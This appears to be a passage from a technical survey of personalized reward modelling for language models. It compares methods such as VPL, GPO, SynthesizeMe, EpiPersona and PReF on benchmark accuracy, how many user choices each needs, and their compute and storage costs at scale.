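Dong and colleagues compared existing methods without proposing one of their own, so they had no new method to favor. They used Llama-2-7B throughout and three datasets with few users but many comparisons per user. PersonalLLM has eight users, each of whom follows a single reward model. From TL;DR they used the five most active annotators, and from P-SOUPS six simulated users with opposing preferences about expertise, detail and style.

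The table shows accuracy on known users, in percent, with the most training data. Dong and colleagues give no intervals.

| Method | PersonalLLM | TL;DR | P-SOUPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made reward model | 62 | 65 | 51 |
| Unpersonalized baseline | 74 | 64 | 49 |
| User ID written in the prompt | 72 | 61 | 50 |
| Three retrieved examples | 51 | 49 | 48 |
| VPL | 74 | 64 | 62 |
| GPO | 81 | 59 | 51 |
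| A separate reward model for each user | 86 | 62 | 80 |
| A learned vector for each user ID | 88 | 68 | 86 |

The last method, which trains one shared reward model and a vector for every user ID, was the most accurate on all three datasets. Its gain over the unpersonalized baseline was smallest on TL;DR, where the annotators agree on about half of the pairs and following the majority vote would match each of them 81–87% of the time. On P-SOUPS, it was 36 points more accurate than writing the user ID in the prompt.

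Retrieved examples did no better than guessing. The model that read them wasn't trained for the task, and it scored 15 points below the baseline on TL;DR, so it couldn't even judge which summaries people generally prefer. These results therefore don't apply to reward models trained with examples, or to the much stronger judges of 2026.

VPL's results on PersonalLLM look like posterior collapse, because its accuracy for each of the eight users equals the baseline's to two decimal places. One of these users disagrees with the majority on two thirds of the pairs, and both models predict that user's choices correctly only 35% of the time. A separate reward model reached 71% for the same user. VPL doesn't always collapse, however, since it gained 13 points on P-SOUPS.

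A vector learned for each user ID can't be used for someone new, so Dong and colleagues tested other methods on new PersonalLLM users. GPO reached 83% accuracy with 30 comparisons from each new user, and 85% with 100 or 300. The baseline scored 74%, and separate models trained on the new users' full data scored 85%. Using the reward model of the most similar known user gave 73–75%, and briefly fine-tuning the baseline on the new user's choices gave 71–73%.

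Dong and colleagues also warn of a "personalization tax", a loss of safety and reasoning ability. A ready-made reward model scored 92% on the safety part of RewardBench, a general test of reward models. It scored 82% after they fine-tuned it separately for each P-SOUPS user, and 70% after they fine-tuned it on all users' choices together. The loss therefore seems to come from training on these data, and personalization made it smaller.

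### EpiPersona: text and vectors for new users

*EpiPersona* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), by a different group from P-GenRM's, compared all three forms on new users from PRISM and Chatbot Arena. It used Ryan and colleagues' split, with 3,033 test comparisons from PRISM and 284 from Chatbot Arena.

EpiPersona separates a person's lasting traits from the circumstances of a single conversation. A language model turns each past comparison into a vector, with instructions to infer the lasting preference behind the choice. The system then replaces this vector with the closest entry in a codebook, a learned list of vectors that all users share (256 for PRISM and 64 for Chatbot Arena). Ines and a stranger who both like direct answers could receive the same entry, though they ask about different subjects. One version combines the entries with the new conversation to write a description of what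 the user probably wants, which an LLM judge reads. Another version scores the responses directly.

The table gives the judges' accuracy in percent. GPT-OSS-120B wrote the plain summaries and the SynthesizeMe personas. The 95% intervals are about ±1.3 points on PRISM and ±4 to 5 points on Chatbot Arena.

| Information about the user | PRISM, GPT-OSS-120B | PRISM, Llama 70B | Arena, GPT-OSS-120B | Arena, Llama 70B |
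|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.30 | 55.90 | 64.36 | 64.18 |
| Five retrieved examples | 56.46 | 56.21 | 62.43 | 64.13 |
| Plain written summary | 56.98 | 57.79 | 63.04 | 64.32 |
| SynthesizeMe | 57.24 | 57.67 | 64.89 | 64.39 |
| EpiPersona | 59.38 | 59.15 | 66.07 | 65.01 |

On PRISM, summaries helped a little more than retrieved examples. Ryan and colleagues found the reverse with their 70B judge, but they had selected and annotated their examples. On Chatbot Arena, none of the differences exceeds the margin of error.

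EpiPersona's lead on PRISM is also modest. A text-only version, in which the judge read a general written persona, scored 57.54%, and a version with vectors but no codebook scored 57.56%. The vectors therefore had no advantage over text without the codebook, which groups similar users together.

The lead may partly reflect better knowledge of people in general. Qwen3-235B wrote the training targets by describing each user's preference after seeing which response the user had chosen. A model trained on these descriptions learns what PRISM participants tend to want in a given conversation, even if it learns nothing about the individual. Giving the model another user's codebook entries would help separate general knowledge from knowledge of the individual, but Zhang and colleagues report no such test.

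EpiPersona reports that its method loses less accuracy on unfamiliar subjects than two written-persona methods, one of them SynthesizeMe. When the new conversation was unlike the user's past ones, its accuracy was 4 points lower than on similar conversations, while the other two methods lost 14 and 18 points. There is no matching figure for a judge without user information, so some of these losses may have occurred because the unfamiliar conversations were harder to judge.

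The version that scores responses directly also beat its rivals, with these results in percent:

| Method | PRISM 3B | PRISM 8B | Arena 3B | Arena 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpersonalized baseline | 56.58 | 57.11 | 51.94 | 54.06 |
| GPO | 55.26 | 56.48 | 53.87 | 56.69 |
| VPL | 58.26 | 58.23 | 56.69 | 54.93 |
| LoRe | 53.57 | 51.70 | 53.17 | 52.48 |
| MRM | 55.65 | 57.14 | 56.79 | 56.68 |
| EpiPersona | 60.23 | 58.54 | 59.57 | 57.45 |

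EpiPersona's intervals are about ±1.8 points on PRISM and more than ±5 on Chatbot Arena, so it is not clearly ahead of VPL in any of the four columns. All the GPO and VPL scores match Ryan and colleagues' to the last digit. Zhang and colleagues evidently took them from that paper, so the scores don't count as a second, independent test.

The choice of baseline matters more than any of these differences. EpiPersona beats an unpersonalized model trained on little data but loses to those trained on much more. On the same split, Ryan and colleagues' unpersonalized models scored 61.66% and 64.29% on PRISM and 69.01% and 68.31% on Chatbot Arena, above EpiPersona in every column. Ryan and colleagues trained these models on tens of thousands of entries, whereas the training split Zhang and colleagues describe has 2,177 target comparisons for PRISM and 103 for Chatbot Arena.

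Even an LLM judge with no user information can score very differently in two papers. Llama-3.3-70B reached 64.18% on Chatbot Arena here and 56.69% in Ryan and colleagues' experiment. This 7.5-point gap is larger than that judge's gain from any persona or set of examples in either paper. The wording of the judge's prompt is one possible cause.

### Personalized RewardBench: the same model with and without a persona

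Ma and colleagues fine-tuned several kinds of reward model from Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on their LaMP-QA pairs, in which one response meets the asker's needs and the other avoids them. The percentages below cover 767 questions on arts, 989 on lifestyle and 1,074 on society, so their 95% intervals are about ±3 points.

| Method | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpersonalized baseline | 59.32 | 57.53 | 60.89 |
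| SynthesizeMe | 59.97 | 58.34 | 62.35 |
| VPL | 58.27 | 67.31 | 67.01 |
| GPO | 58.80 | 66.53 | 67.60 |
| PAL | 48.76 | 49.34 | 51.49 |
| Ready-made Skywork model, 8B | 66.62 | 67.04 | 71.88 |

SynthesizeMe leads the baseline by 5, 8 and 16 questions. Adding the persona to a fixed model usually lowered accuracy, so it is uncertain even whether the persona helps or hurts.

GPO and VPL gained 6 to 10 points on lifestyle and society. These gains are hard to attribute to individual taste, because the dataset has only one question per user and Ma and colleagues had to adapt both methods to work without several comparisons from each person. The Skywork model, which is the same size but has no information about the user, beat both on arts and society.

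### Results from more than one group

The best-supported result on UltraFeedback-P-2 is that VPL improves little on the baseline. Three groups tested it on five language models in total, and its largest gain was 2 points. On real users, several groups have found that an unpersonalized model can match or beat personalized ones. Ryan and colleagues found this on both of their datasets, and Nam and colleagues found it for new PRISM users.

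PLUS's 11-point gain on P-2 comes from one group, and the only other group to test it there found a gain of less than 2 points. No outside group has tested P-TTT's lead yet. GPO's results for new users are also in doubt. It reached 85% on PersonalLLM in Dong and colleagues' experiment and 50% in Wang and colleagues', where half of the test samples came from new users. Wang and colleagues used pairs on which users were more evenly split and gave GPO four comparisons per case instead of at least 30. They also trained it on 100 users with 100 samples each, while Dong and colleagues used eight users with far more data per user.

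## How many choices each form needs

The number of comparisons may explain part of the gap between Group Preference Optimization's two results on PersonalLLM. It also limits what any method can learn about a person.

### How much a choice can reveal

A choice between two responses has two possible outcomes, so it carries at most one bit of information about the user. Errors lower this limit. If a share e of the recorded choices are random mistakes, each choice carries at most

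1 − H(e), where H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e).

If 20% of choices are errors, the entropy of the errors, H, is 0.72 bits and each choice carries at most 0.28 bits, so five choices carry at most 1.4 bits. Telling two equally likely types of user apart takes one bit and telling four apart takes two, so five choices can be enough for two types but not for four.

With two types who disagree on every question, the majority of the five choices identifies the right type 94% of the time. With four types, the best guess is right only 78% of the time, even if each pair of types disagrees on at least three of the five questions. Most real questions are less informative than these, because people agree on many of them.

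A person's taste surely takes more than two bits to describe, so any system that predicts well from a handful of choices must get the rest of the information elsewhere. With summaries and raw examples, much of it comes from the language model's general knowledge of people. Someone who wants short laundry instructions probably wants short recipes too, and a language model can predict this without examples from such a user. Vectors and weights depend more on the users in the training data, whose choices show which tastes exist and which go together. PLUS uses both sources, because its summarizer is a language model trained on many users' choices.

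The user's own prompts are another source of information. A single question that Ines writes can carry far more than one bit, for example about her expertise or her native language. A chatbot writes the responses, so they reveal something about her only through her choice. But what her prompts reveal doesn't always help to predict her choices.

### Accuracy by number of choices

Few experiments vary the number of choices. PLUS and the baselines in Nam and colleagues' paper received only two to four past comparisons per user, so their results show how the forms compare when there is very little evidence about each user. The table lists, in percent, the results from experiments that tested several numbers of choices.

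| Method | Users | Result by number of choices |
|---|---|---|
| SynthesizeMe, 70B judge | Chatbot Arena | about 0.8 points per added comparison, from 2 to 15 |
| P-GenRM, 8B | Chatbot Arena | 59.8 with 1, 64.6 with 2, 72.7 with 3, 72.5 with 4 |
| FSPO (win rate) | Simulated | 65.7 with 1, 69.3 with 2, 72.1 with 4, 82.6 with 8 |
| PReF | Simulated (Attributes) | 77 with 5, 83 with 10, 85 with 20 |
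| VPL | Simulated (Attributes) | 78 with 5, 80 with 10, 80 with 20 |
| PAL | Simulated (Attributes) | 56 with 5, 59 with 10, 61 with 20 |
| PerSPL | Simulated (HelpSteer2) | 65.5 with 10, 66.0 with 50 |
| MRM | Simulated (HelpSteer2) | 64.7 with 10, 64.7 with 50 |

SynthesizeMe needed five comparisons to beat the same judge with no user information. For each point on the curve, Ryan and colleagues kept only users with at least that many context comparisons. The users with at least 15 are therefore a small and unusually active group, and part of the rise in accuracy may come from differences between users rather than from the added comparisons. The rise of 0.8 percentage points per comparison also can't continue indefinitely, since accuracy would reach 100% at about 60 comparisons.

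P-GenRM's accuracy rose 13 points between one comparison and three, and did not rise further with a fourth. Zhang and colleagues argue that a model needs at least three choices to check whether a preference is consistent. But the result at four doesn't show that accuracy has levelled off. When a system is deciding between two equally likely types of user and every choice is equally reliable, a fourth choice never improves on three because it can at most create a tie, but a fifth can help.

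Some of P-GenRM's gain may also have little to do with the individual user, since it scored higher with the histories of eight similar users than with one of the user's own choices. The model may work better with a fuller prompt or when it averages several evaluations.

The PReF results fit the information limit well. Attributes has 84 kinds of simulated user, so identifying one takes log₂ 84 = 6.4 bits. Even without errors, five choices supply at most 5 bits, but ten can supply enough. PReF gained 6 points between five and ten choices and only 2 more by twenty. VPL matched PReF at five choices but gained nothing after ten. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute this plateau to the difficulty of learning from many examples in context.

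PReF also did better with a user's choices than a chatbot did with explicit instructions. PRISM participants had each written a prompt describing how they wanted a chatbot to behave. Responses written with that prompt beat the chatbot's standard responses 61.9% of the time, compared with 76.7% for PReF with five choices and 80.2% with ten. A language model stood in for the participants, making both the choices and the final judgments. PReF also steered the text toward high scores as the chatbot wrote it, so its lead doesn't come only from having more information about the user.

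MRM's flat curve comes from a comparison in *PerSPL*. The data are based on HelpSteer2, a set of responses that people rated for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Each simulated user in this version puts nearly all their weight on one of these five attributes. Identifying that attribute takes only 2.3 bits of information, so ten choices may already be enough. The remaining errors would then come from misjudging which response is, say, more coherent, and more choices from the user can't fix that.

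Later tests of LoRe, the method of Bose and colleagues, varied the amount of data from known users, not new ones. When Lee and colleagues increased the data from 100 to 150 comparisons per known annotator on TL;DR, LoRe's accuracy on new annotators stayed at 61.0%. In *PerSPL*'s version of the same test, accuracy fell from 68.4% to 67.7%. LoRe's base functions had apparently learned what they could from the first 100 comparisons per annotator.

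None of these experiments tests summaries, raw examples and vectors on the same users while varying the number of choices. The claim that one form needs fewer choices than another therefore rests on comparisons across different datasets and measures.

### Asking more informative questions

A system that can choose its questions needs fewer answers. PReF asks about the pair whose score difference is most uncertain given the answers so far. If d is the difference between the two responses' base scores, it measures this uncertainty as

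√(dᵀ H⁻¹ d), where H = Σ p_i(1 − p_i) d_i d_iᵀ + βI.

The sum runs over the user's past comparisons, p_i is the probability the model gives to the user's choice in comparison i, and β is the strength of the penalty on large weights. H is large in directions that earlier questions have covered. The factor p_i(1 − p_i) is 0.25 when the model considers both options equally likely and about 0.05 when it predicts the choice with 95% confidence, so questions whose answers the model can already predict add little to H.

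Suppose Ines's earlier questions compared short responses with long ones that had the same number of specific facts. H might then be 4 for brevity and 1 for facts. A pair that differs by 1 in brevity has an uncertainty of √(1/4) = 0.5, and a pair that differs by 1 in facts has an uncertainty of 1. PReF would next offer two equally long responses, one with more facts. It generates two responses whose base scores differ in the required direction, so it doesn't have to find such a pair in a database.

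With this method, 15 questions gave the same accuracy as more than 40 random ones. Shenfeld and colleagues measured this on simulated users, who don't lose patience however many questions they are asked. The method also requires the system to interrupt users with questions, so it can't help with choices they make in passing.

Schacht, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design*, plan all the questions before the user answers any. Each question asks the user to choose between four images, and the method designs four prompt writers whose images together reveal as much as possible about the user's taste. Since that taste is still unknown, the calculation treats all four images as equally likely to be chosen, and it favors sets of images that differ strongly in the relevant features.

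GPT-4.1-mini simulated users with ten different tastes in style, such as noir or watercolor. After 50 rounds of six choices each, a model trained on planned questions correctly predicted 60.4% of new choices, compared with 51.1% for one trained on random questions and 25% for guessing. Planned questions did better for seven styles and worse for three, including almost 23 points worse for forest scenes. The model trained on planned questions had already reached about 60% after ten rounds, so the remaining 240 choices improved it very little.

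Judging by their description of the data, Schacht and colleagues seem to have tested each model on further questions of the kind it had trained on. If so, the 9-point lead may be partly due to planned questions offering more distinct images, which makes the winner easier to predict.

### Keeping track of uncertainty

Variational Reward Factorization (VRF), by Lee and colleagues, is a low-rank model that represents a user as a range of possible tastes. It scores a new pair as follows:

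1. An encoder reads each past comparison separately and gives a mean μ_i and a variance σ_i² for every entry of the user vector.
2. VRF combines these into one distribution and gives more influence to the comparisons with low variance: μ = Σ(μ_i/σ_i²) / Σ(1/σ_i²) and σ² = 1 / Σ(1/σ_i²).
3. Each base function has a learned distribution of its own. The closer it is to the user's distribution, the larger the weight of that base function.
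4. For a new pair, VRF computes the weighted mean m and the weighted variance v of the score differences under the base functions. It predicts the choice with sigmoid(m / √(1 + πv/8)).

If one comparison gives a mean of 0.9 with a variance of 0.25, and another gives a mean of 0.1 with a variance of 1, the first, clearer comparison counts four times as much, and the combined estimate has a mean of 0.74 and a variance of 0.2.

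For the last step, suppose two base functions with equal weights favor response A by 3 and by −1. The mean is 1 and the variance is 4. An ordinary model would give A a 73% chance, and VRF gives it 65%. If all the weight were on the first function, the variance would be zero and VRF would give A 95%, the same as an ordinary model.

The division makes predictions less confident but doesn't change which response ranks higher. Any gain in pairwise accuracy must therefore come from training, where pairs on which the base functions disagree have less influence. The encoder processes each comparison separately, so two contradictory choices lower the variance in step 2 just as much as two consistent ones. Contradictions can show up only later, if they leave the user's weights spread over several base functions.

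VRF was the most accurate method on new PRISM users with one, three, five, seven and nine past comparisons. With a single comparison, it beat PAL, the next best, by 1.9 points. With 150 comparisons from each known annotator, VRF scored 62.4% on new TL;DR annotators, compared with 60.4% for the unpersonalized model. Replacing the precision-weighted average in step 2 with a plain one lowered accuracy on new PRISM users by a point, about twice the typical variation between runs.

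VRF's clearest benefit is better calibration, which measures whether predictions made with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. On PRISM, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 8.4 points for the unpersonalized model to 2.7 for VRF. The unpersonalized model was right 60% of the time, but it was so overconfident that its average penalty was 0.686, barely better than the 0.693 from always predicting 50–50. VRF's was 0.635. On TL;DR, the gap shrank from 13.5 to 7.6 points with 100 comparisons per known annotator but grew slightly with 150.

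Some of this improvement may not require any information about users. Dividing all of an unpersonalized model's scores by a suitable constant can also correct overconfidence, but Lee and colleagues compared VRF only with the uncorrected version.

### Adding unlabeled responses

People's choices are scarce, but responses are easy to generate. *PerSPL* adds a large pool of single responses with no user name or label. Using them requires predicting whether Ines would like a response when there is no alternative to compare it with.

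Ordinary training doesn't produce scores that let a single threshold separate chosen from rejected responses. Suppose the chosen and rejected responses to one question score 101 and 100, and those to another score 1 and 0. Both pairs are in the right order, but the rejected response to the first question scores far above the chosen response to the second. PerSPL therefore adds a small penalty on the squared average of the two scores in each pair. If this centered both pairs perfectly, the responses in each would score 0.5 and −0.5, and a single threshold would work for both questions.

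PerSPL then fits a curve for each user that converts a score into the probability that the user would choose a response with that score. It labels the pool with this curve, keeps only the confident labels, and trains a new model on these and the real comparisons. It repeats this several times.

The model derives these pseudo-labels from Ines's existing choices, so they contain no new information about her and can only help the model make better use of those choices. The measured gains are therefore small. Across four tests on HelpSteer2 and TL;DR, the unlabeled responses raised accuracy by 0.5 to 1.8 points for known users and by 0 to 0.6 points for new ones. Without the centering penalty, the same responses lowered accuracy for known users by 2.9 to 6.5 points.

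The unlabeled pool helped more when labels were noisy. On PersonalLLM with 20% of the labels flipped, it raised accuracy from 81.5% to 84.7%. The gain shrank to 0.7 points when the pool came entirely from language models that had written none of the labeled responses.

On Chatbot Arena, PerSPL scored 81.0% on new users with 12 comparisons each, while LoRe scored 78.4% and an unpersonalized model trained on the same comparisons scored 78.1%. This test had only 19 new users, and the scores varied by 2 to 3 points between runs. The paper also doesn't report results on these data without the unlabeled responses, so it is unknown how much they contributed to the lead. On noisy data, PerSPL's lead over MRM was largest, at 6.7 points, when half of the labels were flipped. With half flipped, the labels carry no information about anyone's taste, so that lead must come from something other than learning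 users' tastes from them.

### When the unpersonalized score is the better prediction

With little evidence, following the majority can be more accurate than following the user. Suppose 85% of people prefer short answers to household questions, and a single choice reflects a person's taste 80% of the time. If a new user picks a long answer once, the chance that they really prefer long answers is

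(0.15 × 0.8) / (0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2) = 41%.

After the user chooses one long answer, the majority's preference is still the better guess. After a second, the chance that the user prefers long answers rises to 74%, and the system should switch to predicting that preference. If the population were evenly split, the first choice would have been enough. The system therefore needs more choices from users whose tastes are rarer.

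Switching to a personalized model too early can lower accuracy. With one or two comparisons, P-GenRM scored below the fine-tuned unpersonalized model of the same size, which reached 67.2%. It needed three to score higher. PLUS had three comparisons for each new PRISM user and did worse than the baseline. In the Reward Basis Decomposition experiment, fitting personal weights to five choices lowered accuracy by more than a point.

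The number of choices needed to beat an unpersonalized model also depends on which model is the baseline. If SynthesizeMe gained 0.8 points for each comparison after the fifth, it would have reached about 65% at 15 comparisons, still below the 71.5% that the fine-tuned unpersonalized model scored on the full test set.

MRM's shared starting weights and Reward Basis Decomposition's penalty on personal weights both give a user with no past choices a sensible general score, which gradually becomes more personal as the user makes more choices. PReF's penalty instead pulls the weights toward zero. This makes its predictions less confident, but its ranking of responses still depends entirely on the user's few choices.

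### Users with hundreds of choices

Most of this evidence comes from people with short histories. Ryan and colleagues note that their users typically had fewer than 25 comparisons, while a company could learn from hundreds of conversations with the same person. In 2025 they knew of no large, realistic academic dataset with histories that long.

The closest available evidence gives little reason to expect steady gains from more choices per user. Personal weights added nothing for the Community Alignment participants, even though they had long histories. Group Preference Optimization did no better with 300 comparisons from each simulated user than with 100.

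Long histories might still change which method is best. Shenfeld and colleagues estimate that a separate reward model for each user needs about 25 times as much data as PReF to reach the same accuracy. Someone with several hundred choices could supply that much, unlike someone with ten. A 50-word summary, however, can't hold most of what several hundred choices might show. To test such cases, Ryan and colleagues call for a dataset in which the same people repeatedly use a chatbot and rate its responses as their preferences develop.

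## Cost with many users

Longer histories also take more computation to process, and a service with many users must repeat that processing for each of them. The service uses computation to train the shared models, build each user's representation, score each response, and update the representation when the user makes new choices or the developer changes the model. It trains the shared models once for everyone but scores responses every time anyone asks a question.

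### A million users with ten comparisons each

Suppose a service has a million users, each with ten comparisons. Each comparison contains a 100-token question and two 300-token responses, so one user's raw history is 7,000 tokens long. Suppose also that a written summary is about 100 tokens long, a user vector has 512 numbers, and a low-rank model has eight weights per user.

All of these take little storage. A token of English text takes about 4 bytes, and a 32-bit number takes 4. The raw histories therefore take 28 KB per user, the vectors 2 KB, the summaries 0.4 KB and the weights 32 bytes. The raw histories for a million users total 28 GB, which would fit on a phone.

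Reading costs far more. Suppose each user asks one question a day and the reward model, Llama-3.1-8B, scores two candidate responses. The model needs about 16 billion arithmetic operations per token, two for each parameter. A GPU that sustains 400 trillion operations per second, about 40% of an Nvidia H100's peak speed, can therefore read 25,000 tokens per second.

| Form | Storage for all users | Tokens read per user per day | GPU hours per day for all users |
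|---|---|---|---|
| Raw history, read once for each response | 28 GB | 14,800 | 164 |
| Raw history, read once for both responses | 28 GB | 7,800 | 87 |
| Written summary, read once for each response | 0.4 GB | 1,000 | 11 |
| 512-number vector | 2 GB | 800 | 9 |
| Eight weights | 32 MB | 800 | 9 |

The summary takes about two more GPU hours a day than the vector, and the raw history takes between 78 and 155 more. These estimates leave out the extra compute for attention over long prompts, which would add roughly an eighth to the raw history's total.

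Producing a summary or learned vector also takes compute, because a model must first read the user's history. Reading all million histories once takes about 78 GPU hours, and a summarizer also has to write 100 tokens per user. Compared with reading the raw history for every question, a summary saves as much compute as it took to produce by about the second question.

### Prefix caching

Prefix caching lets a server avoid processing the same history again. As a transformer reads a prompt, each layer computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value, which the layer uses when processing later tokens. The keys and values depend only on the token and the text before it, so if two prompts begin with the same history, the server can store the history's keys and values from the first prompt and start processing the second where the history ends.

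The stored numbers take up much more space than the text. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, each with eight key-value heads, and each head produces a key and a value of 128 numbers per token. At 16-bit precision, one token needs

2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes, or about 131 KB.

A cached history of 7,000 tokens takes about 0.92 GB, and a cached summary of 100 tokens takes about 13 MB. A GPU with 80 GB of memory has about 64 GB left after loading the model, enough for about 70 histories or nearly 5,000 summaries. Caching the histories of all million users would take 917 TB.

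A service could move inactive users' caches to disk, but this saves little time. Loading a 0.92 GB cache at 5 GB per second takes 0.18 seconds, while processing the 7,000 tokens again takes 0.28 seconds on the GPU assumed above. Prefix caching therefore helps most while a user is active, when several questions or candidate responses follow the same history.

Reusing cached keys and values requires the start of the prompt to stay the same. Adding Ines's newest comparison at the end of her history leaves the earlier keys and values valid, but removing her oldest one invalidates everything after it. A system that retrieves different examples for each question can reuse little, though its prompts are shorter. *HyperHarness* (2026) writes a small program for each user that selects the relevant parts of their history. In a test of personalized answers with 223 users, this reduced the average prompt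 from 32,510 tokens to 3,150 and matched the score of a model that read the long history.

Processing a user's history can be the main source of delay, even when the history is short. Zhang and colleagues built P-GenRM, which takes three past choices as input and then writes scoring criteria. They found that the main part of the delay came from computing the keys and values for the prompt. Sampling several evaluations from the same prompt added little delay because the system could generate them in parallel.

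### Measured scoring times

Wang and colleagues timed three ways of using four past comparisons, with reward models of half a billion and one billion parameters. P-TTT, which uses the comparisons to update a few of the model's weights, took 2.4 to 4.7 seconds to evaluate a batch of 32 test cases. It was 1.70 to 1.83 times as fast as putting the raw examples in the prompt and 6.21 to 9.72 times as fast as fine-tuning the model for each user.

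P-TTT's lead over raw examples may come mostly from processing the history once instead of twice. With a history of four 700-token comparisons and two responses totaling 800 tokens, the raw-example model processes 6,400 tokens if it repeats the history for each response, while P-TTT processes 3,600. The ratio of 1.78 is within the measured range. Wang and colleagues don't say whether the raw-example model used prefix caching. If it didn't, adding caching would remove much of P-TTT's lead.

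The comparison with fine-tuning uses a worst case, because Wang and colleagues reset the model before every test case and trained it again for three steps, even when consecutive cases came from the same user. A real service could fine-tune once for each user and keep the result. But a full copy of a half-billion-parameter model takes about 1 GB, so a million users would need about 1,000 TB.

P-TTT can store much less. It changes four layers in Qwen2.5-0.5B, and the sum of the updates to each layer takes 4,864 numbers per user. At 16-bit precision, all four layers take 39 KB, somewhat more than the text of ten comparisons. Storing the four changed weight matrices in full would take 35 MB per user.

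Vectors and weights also take less computation when many users might receive the same response, such as a standard help page. In VPL and low-rank models, the language model processes the response before the user information is added, so it can process the page once, and a small calculation then gives each user's score. With eight base functions, scoring the page for a million users then takes eight million multiplications, far less computation than processing a single token with an 8-billion-parameter model. A summary or history usually comes before the response in the prompt, so the model has to process the page again for every user.

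*Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) reuses work in a similar way. The chatbot already computes embeddings of its candidate responses while writing them, and a ranker with 2.8 million parameters can score those embeddings directly. Scoring a pool of candidates took 0.098 milliseconds, compared with 1.7 to 3.9 seconds for reward models with 8 billion parameters. The current version computes the embeddings in a separate pass, which brings the time to 2.1 milliseconds per candidate, about an eighteenth of what the larger models take. Part of the speed difference comes from faster serving software. Writing each short candidate took 10 milliseconds, so making the ranker faster soon stops reducing the total time by much.

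### Training the shared models

Kim and Kim trained both VPL and SPL on a single RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. On UltraFeedback-P-4 with Llama-3.2-3B, VPL took 13.4 GPU hours and SPL took 13.6. With Llama-3.1-8B, they took 23.8 and 23.9 hours. SPL runs each user's comparisons through the encoder twice, but this adds little training time because the encoder is small compared with the language model. SPL also used about 0.4 GB more memory than VPL. Spread over a million users, 13.6 GPU hours is about 0.05 seconds of GPU time per user.

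PLUS needs more hardware. Nam and colleagues used two to four H200s, data-center GPUs with almost six times the memory of an RTX 4090. During reinforcement learning, the summarizer has to write a new summary for every case in a batch. Training also uses four models at once: the summarizer, a frozen copy that keeps it from drifting, a critic that estimates future rewards, and the reward model.

Training on long text histories also takes a lot of computing. In *User Embedding Model for Personalized Language Prompting*, Doddapaneni, Sayana and colleagues (2024) predicted people's favorite film genres from the films they had rated. One model received 50 films as text, almost 16,000 tokens, and another received a vector for each film. The text model needed four times as many cores on Google's TPU processors and four times the training time of a comparable model with short inputs. But the larger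 text model was more accurate, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.557, compared with 0.381 for vectors of the same 50 films and 0.444 for vectors of 100 films.

An unpersonalized reward model has no per-user costs. Ryan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on one A100 GPU and an 8-billion-parameter model on two, and both beat every prompted judge of the same size, as well as VPL, PAL and GPO. A personalized system therefore has to outperform this kind of model by enough to justify its extra per-user costs.

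### Building and updating a user's representation

A plain summary takes one model call, but SynthesizeMe runs ten trials to find good reasoning and ten more to select examples. If a user has ten comparisons and every trial uses all of them for either building or validation, this comes to about 200 calls per user, plus one to write the persona. At 700 tokens or more per call, the model processes at least 140,000 tokens, 20 times the user's history. For a million users, that is at least 140 billion tokens, or about 1,560 GPU hours at the speed assumed above. Ryan and colleagues found that more trials raised accuracy but took longer, and chose ten.

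The finished SynthesizeMe prompt also contains examples with written reasoning, so scoring with it takes an amount of compute closer to that of a raw history than a 100-token summary. Using the persona alone would take less compute, but the examples provided the whole gain with the 70B judge.

Learning from many users can replace a separate search for each one. *HyperHarness* trains once and then builds each new user's program in a single pass. After about 9 to 35 users, it had used fewer tokens in total, including training, than two methods that search separately for each user.

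Cai and colleagues compare methods by how the number of trained parameters grows with the number of users. The number rises steadily for LoRe and PAL, which keep separate weights for each user, and stays constant for VPL and GPO, which take user information as input. But VPL and GPO still require storing each user's history or a vector computed from it. The growth also matters little when each user has few weights. Eight weights for each of a million users total 8 million, or 0.1% of the size of an 8-billion-parameter model.

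Some methods store a larger module for each user. *Beyond Retrieval* (2026), which personalizes text generation, stores about 32,000 numbers per user as a learned prefix. An earlier method trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights, with about 4.2 million numbers per user. At 16-bit precision, a million users would need 64 GB for the prefixes and 8.4 TB for the adapters.

New choices bring further costs, which depend on the form:

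- **Raw examples:** the system adds the new comparison to the history.
- **Summaries:** the model can read the whole history again, now 7,700 tokens, or revise the old summary using the new comparison, about 800 tokens. Revision is cheaper, but an early mistake may survive because the model no longer sees the choices behind it.
- **Vectors:** VPL's language model has to read only the new comparison if the system has kept the embeddings of the old ones. The small encoder then combines them all again.
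- **Low-rank weights:** the system fits a handful of numbers again. MRM takes one gradient step and stores the result.
- **P-TTT:** the system adds one update to the stored sum.

*Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles* (2026) measured how many tokens it takes to keep profiles current in a different task, predicting whether an argument will persuade someone. Two methods that rebuilt the profile from the full history used 21,678 and 42,880 tokens each time. A method that retrieved only the relevant records used 3,429, and its token use didn't grow with the length of the history.

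### Moving to another model

Developers often replace language models, and text carries over to a new model better than vectors do. Ryan and colleagues tested how well prompts transfer by building SynthesizeMe prompts with one model and giving them to another. Prompts transferred well between models larger than 3 billion parameters, and the model that read the prompt mattered more than the model that wrote it. GPT-4o-mini did best on PRISM and benefited even from prompts built by Llama-3.2-3B. The results on Chatbot Arena were similar, though the 70B Llama judge's performance depended heavily on which model had written the prompt.

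A service could build its prompts with a small model and read them with a large one, or build them once with a large model and read them every day with a cheaper one. PLUS summaries also transferred between models when they improved GPT-4o's predictions. However, a small reward model may need new training before it can use summaries well, even if the summaries stay the same. Cached keys and values don't transfer, because they are specific to the model that computed them.

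A user vector also works only with the reward model trained alongside its encoder. If the developer changes the model, they have to retrain the encoder and decoder, then recompute every user's vector from their past choices. For the million users above, VPL's language model would process each question with each of its two responses, or 8,000 tokens per user. That takes about 89 GPU hours, less than the GPU time needed for one day of scoring with uncached raw histories. Low-rank weights need similar work because the new model's base functions will differ from the old model's.

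Refitting also requires the raw histories. If a service deleted them to protect privacy, it can't compute new vectors, and users have to start again. A service that kept only summaries could still give those to the new model.

### Reading, correcting and deleting

Ines can read her raw history, but she would have to work out what a model might infer from it. A summary shows her the inference. If it lists a preference for long answers about history, she can see that this is too general and limit it to questions about causes. Nam and colleagues suggest showing users their summaries and consider letting them edit or remove information, but they did not test this.

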